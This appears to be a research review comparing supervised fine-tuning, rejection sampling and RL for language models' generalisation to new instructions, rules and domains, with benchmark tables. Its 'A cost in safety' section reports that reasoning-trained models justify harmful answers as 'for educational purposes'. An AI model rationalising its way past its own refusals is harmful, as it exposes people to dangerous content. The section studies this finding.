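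The instruction-following experiments used models that another team had released as part of AlpacaFarm, a framework for research on human feedback. A language model wrote the training instructions through Self-Instruct, a procedure that shows the model a few example tasks and asks for new ones like them. OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote the answers for SFT. The reward model was trained on people's comparisons of the SFT model's answers.

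The in-distribution test used new instructions from the same procedure, and AlpacaEval was the milder out-of-distribution test. Kirk and colleagues created a harder one, Sequential Instructions, by asking text-davinci-003 to write requests with several related steps. One request is to sort five emotions into two categories and explain why each belongs there. Another is to summarise the history of the Cold War, explain its outcome and discuss its significance today.

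For each request, GPT-4 judged whether the model's answer or one from text-davinci-003 was better. A model's win rate is the share of requests on which GPT-4 preferred its answer. The paper shows the win rates in charts without listing exact values, so the order of the methods is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

### Results on new instructions

RLHF had the highest win rate on all three tests of unfamiliar instructions, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT.

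All three methods had about the same generalisation gap between the in-distribution test and AlpacaEval, so the reward-based methods kept their lead but did not extend it. On Sequential Instructions, RLHF's gap was much smaller than SFT's. Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF's advantage may grow as requests differ more from the training data.

Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the methods directly. RLHF and best-of-16 each had a win rate against SFT about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the in-distribution test. By this measure, the reward-based methods generalised slightly better than SFT even on the milder shift. The difference is small, though, and they describe RLHF as similar to SFT or slightly worse on the easier shifts once they account for in-distribution performance.

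The Sequential Instructions result is the most interesting one for a model that has to handle unfamiliar requests, but it has at least two possible explanations. RLHF may have trained the model to do everything a user asks. It may also have trained the model to write more, since Kirk and colleagues note that their RLHF models tend to give longer answers. A longer answer is more likely to cover a second and third step, and GPT-4 chose the better answer overall without checking each step. Hu and colleagues tested the same ability more directly by checking by hand which steps their models carried out, but they did not test RLHF.

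Nobody has established why RLHF would generalise better. Kirk and colleagues mention two possible explanations, which these experiments did not test. The first, suggested by Yoav Goldberg, is that demonstrations can force a model to give answers its knowledge does not support, while RL rewards it only for answers it can already produce. The second comes from work on imitation learning, where methods that train on the learner's own behaviour generalise better than plain copying because they cover situations missing from the demonstrations. If either explanation is right, RFT should share some of the benefit, since it also trains on answers the model wrote.

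### From Reddit posts to news articles

In the summarisation test, Kirk and colleagues trained the models themselves, using about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and 64,000 human comparisons between summaries. Best-of-16 beat RLHF, and both beat SFT, on Reddit posts and on news articles. All three methods did worse on news, by fairly similar amounts. The order of best-of-16 and RLHF differed from the instruction tests, which used models with different training procedures, and Kirk and colleagues did not investigate why.

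From Reddit posts to news, the win rate fell by the same number of points for best-of-16 as for SFT. Selection therefore added as many points on news as on Reddit, and the whole decline came from the SFT model that wrote the candidates. The reward model still worked well on news, agreeing with human preferences 71.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% on Reddit summaries. People also agree with one another less often about news summaries, so the reward model may not have become any worse.

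The judge is a weaker point in this test than the paper suggests. Kirk and colleagues had people judge a sample of the same comparisons, using 25 inputs from each of the two summarisation tests and two people per comparison:

| Summaries | Win rate according to GPT-4 | Win rate according to people |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, RLHF | 40% | 48% |
| Reddit, SFT | 40% | 40% |
| News, RLHF | 24% | 30% |
| News, SFT | 8% | 30% |

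Kirk and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's judgments agree well with people's, and the two matched on 69% to 74% of individual comparisons. But GPT-4 rated the SFT model's news summaries far lower than people did. RLHF generalised better than SFT according to GPT-4, but people rated the two equally on news, and in their ratings SFT's performance had dropped less in the move to news. Twenty-five articles are too few to settle the matter, but the disagreement makes the size of RLHF's advantage on news uncertain. For the instruction tests, the paper relies on other researchers' earlier checks of GPT-4.

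Kirk and colleagues also tested five sizes of Meta's older OPT models, from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. They split the Reddit data by post length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. At the largest size, best-of-64 again performed best, followed by RLHF and then SFT, on both familiar and held-out posts. SFT had the most difficulty with longer posts, while changes in sentiment and forum had almost no effect on it. Here they scored the outputs with a separate reward model trained on the same human preference data as the reward models used for best-of-64 and RLHF, which probably favoured those two methods.

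### What happened to the variety of answers

Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries per post at a temperature of 1 and measured their variety in three ways. They counted distinct sequences of one to five words, correcting for length. They compared the summaries' meanings using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. They also used a model that detects whether one sentence implies or contradicts another.

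RLHF greatly reduced the variety of LLaMA's summaries in wording and meaning, but left the measure based on contradictions about the same. The paper gives exact scores for the OPT models. At 6.7 billion parameters, across summaries of the same post, the score for distinct word sequences was 0.79 after SFT and 0.07 after RLHF, while the score for differences in meaning was 0.45 after SFT and 0.06 after RLHF. When Kirk and colleagues instead compared single summaries of many different posts, both models scored 0.87 for word sequences and 0.73 for meaning. The RLHF model therefore still wrote different summaries for different posts, but nearly the same summary each time it was given the same post.

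Best-of-N outputs varied between posts about as much as SFT outputs did. Kirk and colleagues did not report how much Best-of-N outputs varied for a single post, which would have been more useful for predicting the effect of RFT. They also found no meaningful differences in variety between the instruction-following models, possibly because their measures suit answers of about a sentence and instruction answers are longer.

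Kirk and colleagues tried KL penalties of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0 in RLHF on the summarisation task. Stronger penalties reduced variety further and generally lowered the win rate. This is strange because a strong enough penalty should return the model to its starting point, the SFT model, which was much more varied. The paper offers no explanation. At least in this setup, a developer could not trade performance for variety by adjusting the penalty.

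### What the models learned from

These experiments do not test RFT, because none of them trained a model on its own selected answers. Kirk and colleagues used best-of-16 only to choose answers at test time.

The instruction experiment also didn't test SFT on answers written by people. The SFT model was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, and GPT-4 then compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003. A perfect imitation would win about half the time, whereas a model that was then trained on human preferences could do better. This limits SFT's absolute score, but it doesn't explain why SFT fell further behind on requests with several steps.

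Both RLHF and best-of-16 also used thousands of human comparisons, which SFT did not have. Their lead could come from this extra information as much as from the way they used it.

Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, largely removed this imbalance by giving SFT and RL the same 100,000 instructions and written answers. In the RL version, the model wrote eight answers of its own for each instruction, and each answer's reward was the similarity between its embedding and the written answer's embedding. A paraphrase of the written answer could therefore earn a high reward, unlike in SFT.

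Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the INFINITY dataset, had an AlpacaEval win rate of 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RL and 30.7% after SFT followed by RL. The gain from combining them suggests that fixed and sampled answers contribute different things. The comparison is not perfectly even, because Wang and colleagues adjusted the RL learning rate for each model family but used a single rate for SFT throughout. The embedding model also added some outside information about which texts are similar.

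RL preserved more of Llama-3.1-8B's existing knowledge and reasoning than SFT did, but improved its programming less. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the model scored 33.0 before fine-tuning, 23.1 after SFT on a sample of Tülu data, and 32.7 after RL with the smaller of two embedding models. On HumanEval's programming problems, its score rose from 37.2 to 44.5 with SFT and to 40.2 with RL.

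SFT can even make a model worse at the kind of instructions it was trained to follow. *Instructions are all you need* compares SFT with RL on requests that carry several constraints, such as a required format and a required style. On CFBench, an in-distribution test that counts how many requests a model satisfies completely, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 47 before further training, 43 after SFT and 52 after RL. The same model gained less from RL on tests with constraints unlike those in training. It improved by 2.6 points on ComplexBench, 1.7 on Collie and 2.5 on AgentIF, which is based on instructions given to software agents. The paper does not report SFT scores on those three tests, so its results don't show which method generalised better.

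### Constraints that were missing from training

Newer tests make it clearer which part of a request is unfamiliar. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests constraints that a short program can check. The older IFEval test has 25 types of constraint, and by 2025 many models scored above 80% on it. IFBench adds 58 new types across 300 requests, such as including two statements for every question in the answer. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench.

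Pyatkin and colleagues started with Tülu 3 8B after it had gone through SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They then applied group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of RL in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. The training prompts contained the IFEval constraints and 29 new ones, none of which appears in IFBench.

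| Stage of Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| SFT, DPO and GRPO on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |

The final model satisfied more than twice as many unseen constraints as the SFT model. The gap between IFEval and IFBench narrowed only from 52.1 points to 47.6, partly because the IFBench constraints are harder as well as new. Each stage also added training data, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from RL.

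Pyatkin and colleagues separately compared DPO and GRPO using the same prompts, checking programs and starting model. Starting from the SFT model, GRPO scored 85.8 on IFEval and 28.6 on IFBench, while DPO scored 76.9 and 25.2. Starting from the model that had already gone through DPO, GRPO led by 10.0 points on IFEval and 1.3 on IFBench. IFBench has 300 requests, so differences of one to three points could easily be chance. GRPO's clear advantage was therefore mostly on IFEval, whose constraints the model had practised.

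To make preference pairs for DPO, Pyatkin and colleagues sampled answers from five models and used those that met every constraint as the preferred answers. SFT on these preferred answers would have been rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT) with several source models, but their comparison did not include it.

Their sampling still shows that if RFT kept only fully correct answers, it would train mostly on simple requests. The five models met every constraint in only 6% to 26% of cases. Of those cases, 54% had a single constraint and just 2% had five, the maximum. Yet in the GRPO experiments, training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though no IFEval request has more than three and no IFBench request has more than two. GRPO can use the difficult prompts because its reward adds up the constraints that an answer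 satisfies, so an answer that meets three out of five still gets some reward. RFT could also use them by ranking answers on partial success, but it would then train on some flawed ones.

Pyatkin and colleagues also report that training on more constraints, and more kinds of them, improved generalisation. When they changed the numbers within familiar constraints, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked about as well as training on the tested range alone, and often better. When they removed whole categories of constraints from training, IFEval scores fell most without length or keyword constraints and hardly at all without rules about capital letters or format.

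*VerIF* (2025) reports a similar finding from RL on five types of constraint. Scores improved on most of the types in IFEval, including some absent from training, but they improved more on the types covered in training.

A model can get better at satisfying constraints while its answers get worse. The GRPO stage cut Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5 to 21.3, as the model began to satisfy the constraint at the expense of the task. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a general reward model to the checker, the AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, erasing most of the gain on unseen constraints.

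### More steps than in training

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) directly tests RFT on longer instructions. Each problem gives the model a range of whole numbers. The model must apply filters and transformations in a given order, then report a single result, such as the sum. Training problems had two to five steps and ranges of up to 200 numbers, while out-of-distribution problems had six to eight steps and ranges of 201 to 1,000 numbers. This tests whether a model can follow a longer procedure, but the operations were familiar and the instructions were much more uniform than users' requests.

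Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 problems. For RFT, the original model wrote 192 answers to each problem, and training used the correct ones after the removal of exact duplicates. GRPO used the same number of sampled answers in total but drew them from the model as it changed. RFT had the more careful tuning, with 27 trial runs to choose its settings, while GRPO used a published recipe. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs for each trained model:

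| Training | 2–5 steps | 6–8 steps | Answers cut off on 6–8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 25.0 | 13.0 |
| RFT on easy problems | 65.9 | 25.5 | 10.5 |
| RFT on mixed problems | 69.6 | 27.3 | 12.2 |
| GRPO on easy problems | 74.3 | 33.8 | 26.2 |
| GRPO on mixed problems | 78.8 | 30.8 | 47.5 |

GRPO scored higher on the longer problems, but many of its answers reached the limit of 4,352 tokens and counted as wrong. For this reason, Chaudhry draws no conclusion about how the two methods compare out of distribution. This caution is sensible, because if every cut-off answer from the RFT model trained on easy problems had been correct, its score would have been 36.0%, above GRPO's 33.8%. GRPO's lead might also have grown with a higher limit, since more of its models' answers were cut off.

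The RFT results are easier to interpret because the limit affected the RFT models about as often as the original model. Training on many different correct answers raised accuracy on longer problems by 0.5 to 2.3 points, or at most about five more correct answers out of 200. But RFT barely improved accuracy on the familiar problems either, so there was very little improvement to transfer. The experiment is evidence against using a single round of RFT on 100 problems to raise accuracy, but it doesn't show whether a larger gain would have transferred.

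Hou and colleagues got a substantial gain from SFT on correct sampled answers to thousands of mathematics problems. SFT came close to RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics when it used as many correct answers as RL had produced in training. Those tasks covered different subject matter but did not specifically test new kinds of instruction.

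## Experiments on changed rules and new domains

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) used a card game and a navigation task to test how models handle changed rules. Its title became a popular summary of how supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) differ, but several later papers dispute that summary.

### A card game and street directions

In the card game, the model receives four cards and must combine their values with ordinary arithmetic to make 24, using each card once. The training prompt gave jacks, queens and kings a value of 10 each. The test prompt gave them values of 11, 12 and 13. A king, an eight, a five and an ace make 10 + 8 + 5 + 1 = 24 under the training rule. Under the new rule the same sum is 27, so the model needs another solution, such as (13 − 8) × 5 − 1. Every test hand included a face card, so the model always had to calculate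 with a card value it had never used in training.

In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through real streets, one action at a time. The training prompts gave the possible turns as compass directions, such as "north", while the test prompts gave them as relative directions, such as "slightly right". Both tasks had an image version and a text-only version.

Chu and colleagues also changed the appearance of the tasks while keeping the rules the same. They trained one model on black cards and tested it on red ones. They trained another on routes in New York and tested it on 18 routes in nine cities.

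Chu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal computation for each. The SFT answers were correct formulas and next actions, without extended reasoning. They came from an expert solver and recorded routes, so they were quite unlike the answers a person would write to a user's request.

### Results under the new conditions

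| Test condition | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| New turn commands, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| New turn commands, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| New card colour | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The card scores are the share of hands solved, and the scores for new turn commands are the share of single steps that were correct. The paper shows results under the training rules only in charts. Under those rules, SFT roughly matched RL except in the image version of the card game, where none of ten further SFT runs with different settings exceeded 30%.

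RL improved every score in the table, while SFT lowered them all. The largest fall was in text navigation, where the starting checkpoint already chose the right action 80.8% of the time with the new commands. Further SFT removed this ability, so the result is partly forgetting and partly a failure on new instructions.

Some of the other differences are small. RL gained only 3 to 3.5 points under the new card values. The percentages for new cities match 3 of the 18 routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after SFT, so RL's gain would be large but SFT's loss would be a single route.

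The test procedure also suited RL. After a wrong formula, the model received feedback from a program that it had failed and could try again, up to five times. RL training included these retries, whereas the main SFT examples contained only a prompt and a perfect answer. When Chu and colleagues varied the number of attempts in the text card game, RL improved the score under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten. Much of RL's advantage in this game therefore seems to come from learning to use feedback.

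### Why RL still needed SFT

Chu and colleagues also tried RL on the pretrained model without SFT, and every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling answers, and the scoring program could not extract a formula from them, so there was nothing to reward. SFT gave the answers a stable format, and RL could then improve their content. They note that DeepSeek had succeeded without SFT, but with a different pretrained model.

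Too much SFT produced a checkpoint that chose fewer than 1% of actions correctly under the new navigation rule, and RL could not restore its performance. The comparison is therefore between SFT alone and a moderate amount of SFT followed by RL.

### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* repeats the card experiment with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and adds Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A search program supplied 3,981 Sokoban positions with the correct next move. The training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for example to the letters A to D.

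Scores with the renamed moves usually rose briefly during SFT and then fell to nearly zero. The researchers attribute this to the list of moves being identical in every training prompt, which let the model ignore it without increasing the loss. To test this, they told the model to answer with numbers but accepted only the original words as correct. Qwen succeeded 93% of the time and Llama 90%, close to their scores on the ordinary puzzle (98% and 92%). Both had learned to solve Sokoban and were ignoring the new names. Llama also ignored the new card values in the card game, but Qwen scored only 1% under the old values, so fixed prompts don't explain all of its errors.

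The researchers then varied the rules in training. Each Sokoban prompt assigned random words to the four moves, and the card prompts gave face cards several different values. Separately, they replaced the bare answers with answers that wrote out the reasoning. These are Llama's success rates in percent:

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed as letters | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12 and 13 |
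|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers, fixed rule | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare answers, varied rules | 89 | 12 | 64 | 6 |
| Reasoning, fixed rule | 32 | 24 | 91 | 86 |
| Reasoning, varied rules | 95 | 30 | 93 | 89 |
| Brief SFT, then RL | 18 | 2 | 87 | 76 |

Varied rules nearly solved the problem of renamed moves. On the card values from Chu and colleagues' test (last column), varied rules alone raised Llama's score only from 0% to 6% and Qwen's from 6% to 7%. The paper claims that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues found, but in the card game most of the improvement came from the written-out reasoning.

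A likely reason is that bare answers let the model memorize solutions. When no card is worth more than 10, there are at most 715 different sets of four values, far fewer than the 10,000 training examples. A model that has memorized solutions for these sets can handle a face card worth 5 once it reads the rule, but it has to work out a new solution for a hand containing a 13.

The reasoning answers in the successful version of SFT came from another model, Qwen3-8B, after RL training had improved it on each task. The researchers used rejection sampling: Qwen3-8B wrote 16 answers to each question, and they kept the correct ones. This result supports training on checked reasoning but provides no evidence about answers written by people.

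The comparison with RL is also weak for Sokoban, where Llama solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT on reasoning. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average on the tests themselves, which inflates all the results, especially for any method whose scores peaked and then fell.

### Scores that fall and then recover

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed the subject matter instead of the rules. They fine-tuned pretrained models on 20,480 mathematics problems with long written-out reasoning. Qwen3-32B wrote several answers to each problem, and a program kept only the correct ones. The tests covered programming, science and general instructions as well as mathematics.

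After one pass over the data, Qwen3-14B-Base was much better at mathematics but had improved little in programming and science. It scored lower than the pretrained model on IFEval, which tests checkable constraints, and on AlpacaEval, which tests open-ended requests. This matched earlier reports that SFT generalises poorly. Ren and colleagues continued training for eight passes, and most of the scores that had dropped rose above their starting values. Over the whole run, the model's score rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 44.1% to 63.3% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on IFEval.

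The model's answers became shorter at the same time. Early in training, it wrote very long answers and repeatedly explored approaches that led nowhere. Later, its correct answers included more checking. Ren and colleagues suggest that a model first copies the length and style of the reasoning, and learns to use that reasoning productively only with more training.

Repeating a small set of examples also worked better than training once on a larger set. With the same number of training steps and the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. Clear overfitting appeared only after 16 passes at a high learning rate that never decreased.

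Longer training may not repair every failure of SFT. In the Sokoban and card experiments, 15 passes over short answers produced a brief rise followed by a collapse, roughly the opposite of the pattern above. Long reasoning is harder to learn, and a model can't fit it as easily by memorizing a few words per example.

Recovery also depended on the model. On the same data, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters improved broadly, the 8 and 4 billion models improved less, and the 1.7 billion model gained little or got worse on every test. The smallest model kept writing long answers, apparently without learning to use them. Size alone doesn't determine the result, since InternLM2.5-20B, which is larger than all of them but started out weaker at reasoning, gained less than Qwen3-14B from some of the data.

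### Solutions written by people

Ren and colleagues also ran the comparison that says most about human-written demonstrations. They kept the same mathematics questions and replaced the model's answers with solutions by people from NuminaMath, a public collection. Another version kept the model's final worked solution but removed the long reasoning before it. A fourth dataset had long reasoning about Countdown, a number game similar to the card task. The table gives IFEval scores in percent:

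| Training data | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | InternLM2.5-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 54.8 | 51.1 |
| Human-written solutions | 52.8 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Model-written solutions without long reasoning | 71.7 | 63.7 | 52.6 |
| Model-written solutions with long reasoning | 68.9 | 56.6 | 46.9 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.6 |

Training on the human-written solutions made all three models worse at following instructions, lowering their IFEval scores by 11 to 17 points. Qwen3-14B's programming score also fell, from 37.5% to 20.4%, and even its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems like those in training, fell from 77.8% to 74.8%. Longer training brought little or no recovery.

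Ren and colleagues attribute the damage to the poor quality of the human solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. That is plausible, but the datasets differ in several other ways. A program had checked the model-written answers, and their style was more uniform. They also came from a larger model in the same family as the two Qwen models, so they may have been closer to what those models would have written. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because InternLM is from a different family and still lost 12 points. Separating these causes would require human solutions that were complete, checked and similar in length to the model's.

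The table also shows that the best kind of training answer depends on the task. Long reasoning in the answers gave large gains on mathematics and, for Qwen3-14B, on programming and science, but all three models followed instructions better when trained without it. Training on Countdown, which requires only simple arithmetic, likewise raised Qwen3-14B's MATH500 score to 91.5% but lowered its IFEval score.

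### A cost in safety

Training on long mathematical reasoning also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests. Ren and colleagues tested the models on HEx-PHI, a set of such requests, and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. The share of requests that got a fully harmful answer rose substantially in all three models. It rose much less when the training data had the same questions and final solutions without the long reasoning.

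Before this training, the models often refused in a sentence or two. Afterwards they might begin with a warning, justify answering by describing the request as "for educational purposes", and then give harmful details. Ren and colleagues found such self-justification in 6.3% of answers before training, 31.0% after training on solutions alone and 67.3% after training on long reasoning. They suspect that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including their own tendency to refuse.

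The matched datasets are good evidence that the long reasoning caused most of the damage. It is less certain that self-justification explains why. Self-justification rose and fell closely with the rate of harmful answers across checkpoints (a correlation of 0.979), but both could reflect how far training had progressed. A longer answer also has more room for a phrase that the detector counts. Developers face the same practical problem either way, because the training data contained only mathematics and checking it for harmful content would have found nothing.

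### The source and number of answers

Hou and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons gave SFT the wrong kind of answers and too few of them. In their mathematics experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, RL sampled eight answers per question in each pass, while ordinary SFT had one correct answer per question. The SFT answers all came from models, either the stronger Qwen3-14B or a copy of Qwen2.5-7B already trained with RL.

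With one answer per question, SFT fell short of RL on the twelve tests outside mathematics. Two of these tests, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+, account for much of the difference, so the right-hand column below gives the average without them:

| Training | Average of 12 tests | Average of the other 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8 | 37.5 |
| RL | 43.8 | 44.7 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 34.9 | 41.7 |
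| SFT on the RL-trained model's answers | 38.7 | 43.2 |
| SFT on 70% RL-trained, 30% Qwen3-14B | 40.1 | 44.5 |

MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. The model trained on Qwen3-14B's answers scored 1.1%. A score that far below chance usually means the scoring program couldn't find an answer in the expected form. Without the two tests, RL's lead over SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers shrinks from 8.9 points to 3.0, and its lead over the mixed data almost disappears. The formatting failure still matters, since users need answers in the form they ask for.

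Hou and colleagues then increased the number of SFT answers to match the number used in RL. The largest datasets had about 138,000 examples, including roughly 98,000 whose final answers were wrong. SFT on answers from the RL-trained model averaged 43.7 across the twelve tests, and a mixture with 10% from Qwen3-14B averaged 44.4, compared with 43.8 for RL. Each average comes from a single training run and has a standard error of about 0.4, so the mixture's lead of 0.6 could easily be chance. In a repeat with Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5. Hou and colleagues conclude that SFT can generalise better than RL, but these results support only the claim that it can match RL.

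More answers from the stronger model helped much less, raising the average from 34.9 to 36.7. The best source was a model already trained with RL, so a developer who followed this recipe would have to run RL first. SFT passed on the generalisation that RL had produced, which is useful for understanding the loss. The largest datasets also include wrong answers, unlike those in RFT. When trained on correct answers alone, SFT nearly matched RL using about 39,600 of them.

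The extra answers did more than add computation. When Hou and colleagues kept every question but repeated a smaller set of distinct answers, the average score outside mathematics fell. This seems to conflict with the benefit that Ren and colleagues found from repetition, but Ren and colleagues reduced the number of questions and used one long answer for each. Hou and colleagues also trained at a lower learning rate. Neither paper tests which difference explains the disagreement.

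### More varied instructions

Varying the instructions is an alternative remedy for SFT's failures that needs no sampling from the model being trained. The cleanest evidence for it is the Sokoban experiment, which varied only the names and kept the puzzles and moves the same. Llama's score with unseen names rose from 0% to 89% because the training varied exactly what the test later changed. Varying the names did little for larger puzzles, and Qwen's score on the larger grid with two boxes fell from 19% to 9%. Pyatkin and colleagues found a similar benefit with RL, where training on more kinds of constraint helped with unseen ones.

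For ordinary requests, the evidence is less direct. Li, Li and colleagues (*From Macro to Micro*, AAAI 2026) selected training sets of equal size from 117,000 public instructions. They varied the sets by broad topic, by finer tags for subject and intent, or by the number of different tokens, applying each method to either the instructions or the answers. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron rewrite all the answers to reduce differences in quality. In the main experiments, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena Hard, two collections of general requests. A score of 50 meant the model did as well as one trained on 10,000 random examples.

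The table shows how many points the fitted trend adds between the least and most varied training sets:

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of instructions | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
| Tags of instructions | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in instructions | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of answers | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of answers | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
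| Tokens in answers | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

More varied topics and tasks helped, but the benefit shrank as the training sets grew. A wider vocabulary in the instructions made the results worse. Li and colleagues conclude that varying the tokens in the answers works best, and suggest that it reduces overfitting.

Each instruction in this experiment had only one answer, and the variety was between answers to different instructions, so the experiment didn't test whether training on varied answers to each instruction helps. Choosing answers with more varied tokens also changes which instructions are in the training set, and probably their subjects. Longer answers don't seem to explain the trend, since it remained when the researchers held length at about 500 tokens. But the trend was no longer clear when they counted words instead of tokens, which is odd if a richer vocabulary helps.

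The model that wrote the training answers also judged the results, so it may have favoured answers in its own style. Li and colleagues report that its judgments reversed those of the usual judge, GPT-4 Turbo, in only 8% of cases. They did not separate familiar from unfamiliar requests, so the gains could come from either.

### From one failure to a general rule

Chu and colleagues conclude that memorization comes from the "fundamental nature of SFT training" rather than from the data. They base this on one further experiment with the text card game, in which the training examples included mistaken attempts and the checker's feedback. SFT still did badly under the new card values, which rules out that change to the data as a remedy. But the experiment did not test the most relevant changes, which are varying the card rule across prompts and adding the kind of written-out reasoning that later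 proved effective.

The later card experiment kept the SFT loss but changed those parts of the data, and Llama's score under the same new values rose from 0% to 89%. The loss alone therefore can't be the cause of the failure. However, the loss does let a model ignore a rule that never changes in training, and a developer can't vary every rule that users might later change. RL on a fixed rule has a similar weakness in principle, but it did much less harm in Chu and colleagues' tests.

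These successes do not show that SFT always generalises, because the successful runs relied on varied rules, checked reasoning, a capable pretrained model or answers from a model trained with RL, and often on several of these. Training on a fixed set of short demonstrations written by people may involve none of them, and in the one direct test here it made the models worse at following instructions. Direct comparisons with RL also depend on the set-up. Using the same questions and number of updates for both methods, Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning beat GRPO on all five reasoning tests and had mixed results on general ones. However, they did not equalise total computation, and they caution that GRPO is sensitive to the design of the reward.

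Other recent evidence still favours RL. Bai, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, divided reasoning into five skills, including calculation, listing all possible cases and tracing a process step by step, and compared SFT and RL versions of Qwen3 models on each. RL kept the skills fairly balanced, while SFT tended to strengthen one or two and push others below the level of the pretrained model. Neither method transferred well from mathematics to tasks that need little reasoning. The largest model they tested was Qwen3-14B-Base, the same model that recovered with longer training in Ren and colleagues' experiments. Ren and colleagues have released their intermediate checkpoints, so other researchers could test the five skills on them to see whether the unevenness also fades with longer training.

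## Experiments that train on the model's own accepted answers

Most of the SFT experiments so far used answers from people or from other models. In RFT the model trains on answers it wrote itself, which should be closer to what it would write anyway. Researchers can test whether this closeness helps by keeping the instructions the same and changing where the answers come from.

### Replacing some of the reference answers

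*Selective Self-Rehearsal* (Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues, 2024) tests a cautious version of the idea, called SSR, which replaces a reference answer only when the model's own answer is as good. Gupta and colleagues had Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 answer each training question once, and used a larger model, Mixtral-8x7B, to compare each answer with the reference. They then trained Mistral on the resulting mix of its own answers and reference answers.

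One training question asks whether a driver needs insurance to register a car. The reference answer and Mistral's own answer give the same information, but the original model assigned a log probability of −109.9 to the reference and −2.4 to its own answer. Training the model to always give the reference would therefore move it about 110 nats from the original, compared with 2.4 nats for its own answer.

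The task was to answer questions from a supplied document, or to decline if the document did not contain the answer. Mistral already answered well when the answer was there, but it often made one up when it wasn't. Gupta and colleagues trained it on either Natural Questions, whose reference answers are short phrases, or MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about documents. They tested each model on both datasets and on MuSiQue, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. The unfamiliar tests differed from the training data in subject matter, question style and amount of reasoning, but the task was the same.

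The scores below measure how many of the reference answer's words appear in the model's answer. A correct refusal counts as 100, and a wrong decision about whether to answer counts as 0.

| Trained on | Tested on | Before training | SFT | SSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiDoc2Dial | MultiDoc2Dial | 41.6 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Natural Questions | Natural Questions | 49.3 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | Natural Questions | 49.3 | 61.2 | 63.1 |
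| Natural Questions | MultiDoc2Dial | 41.6 | 37.9 | 45.0 |
| MultiDoc2Dial | MuSiQue | 61.7 | 48.8 | 65.3 |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 61.7 | 45.5 | 62.3 |

SFT left the model worse than before training in three of the four tests on an unfamiliar dataset. SSR improved it in all four, though by less than a point in one.

The scoring somewhat favours SSR, because longer answers are more likely to include the reference's words and SFT on Natural Questions taught the model to answer in short phrases. For example, when a user asked what to do about a change in income, the SFT model copied "Recalculate my monthly payment" from the document. SSR's lead was smaller in deciding whether to answer at all, which is the skill the training was meant to teach. On the unfamiliar datasets, the SSR models made the right decision 0.1 to 6.3 percentage points more often than the SFT models.

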